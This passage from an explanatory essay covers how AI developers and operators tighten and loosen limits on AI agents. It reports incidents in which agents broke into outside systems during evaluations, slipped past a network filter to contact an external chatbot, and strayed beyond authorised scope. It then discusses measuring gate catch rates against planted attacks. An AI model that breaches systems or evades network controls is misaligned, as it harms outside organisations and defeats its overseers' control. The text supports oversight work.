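Limits also tighten, usually after visible harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments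 for several weeks.

OpenAI tightened its limits again in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Pausing tool use is stricter than any approval gate because an agent without tools can't act at all.

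The September incident came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI resumed too early, since the incident might also have happened after a longer pause. To learn from such a pause, a company would have to compare attempted breaches per 1,000 actions before and after it, with the same monitoring in both periods.

These episodes are evidence that competition does not always weaken limits. Both companies accepted delays to valuable work, and OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. But the pauses applied to the companies' own training and testing. In the same weeks of August, Anthropic was reducing the number of approvals in its customers' coding sessions. An operator should therefore record each limit separately, because an overall impression of caution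 can hide the loosening of a particular limit.

Emergency limits also need a condition for lifting them. In the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident of having additional safeguards. This is better than a fixed date, when work would resume even if nothing had changed, but "confident" leaves much to judgement. A measurable condition, such as catching more than 95% of a new set of planted attacks, would be harder to relax under pressure.

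### Expiry dates and measured error rates

Exceptions accumulate partly because it takes effort to remove one but not to keep one. Expiry dates reverse this. Suppose the invented company's staff add two exceptions a week. Without expiry dates, 104 would be in force after a year. If each exception lapses after 30 days unless staff renew it, and they renew half of those that come due, the number settles at about 17. Staff then make about four renewal decisions a week, which is a small part of the usefulness cost of the company's limits.

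Renewal can turn into another prompt that people click through. To prevent this, the renewal request could show how often the agent used the exception, what it did with it, and whether the random audit found any harm. An exception the agent hasn't used for a month can lapse without loss of usefulness. A broad one, such as permission to run any Python program, can often shrink to the few programs the agent ran.

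An operator can require a measured error rate before loosening a limit permanently. Suppose the invented company is willing to stop reviewing updates to customer records if fewer than one in 1,000 is harmful. If it checks 3,000 updates and finds no harmful ones, it can be about 95% confident that the rate is below this limit. If it checked only 500 and the true rate were two in 1,000, it would have a 37% chance of finding no harmful updates and wrongly removing the gate. The company should fix the sample size in advance, because a team that checks the results every week and stops at the first good one will loosen limits too often. It also has to repeat the measurement when the model changes.

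The company should compare each proposed change to a gate with the gate it originally approved, because small losses add up. Suppose it accepts any change that reduces the gate's catch rate by up to a twentieth of its current value. A catch rate of 80% could fall to 76% after one change, which may be acceptable, but to 59% after six. If the company compared each proposal only with last month's gate, it would never see a large loss.

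The operator can also loosen a limit for a random half of its tasks first. This measures how many extra tasks the agent completes and any increase in harm, and it leaves the other half protected if the change turns out badly. The operator should set the rule for reversing the change before the trial starts. Otherwise, staff will be used to the faster agent by the time the results arrive and will have a reason to explain away bad ones.

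Vendors' updates need the same treatment, because a new version can be stricter in one respect and looser in another. Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier after Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked it. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Although this is an improvement overall, it would still loosen the limit for an operator whose most serious risk lies in that 2%, and only the operator's own planted tests would reveal it.

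Some limits should stay in place however well the agent performs on average. Among the people Vorwerck interviewed, the Nuro engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding returns to manual approval when the agent reviews colleagues' work on his behalf, and a manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic says Claude Code's deny rules apply even in the mode that bypasses prompts. Writing the few unacceptable actions into such rules keeps them blocked if the mode or default later changes.
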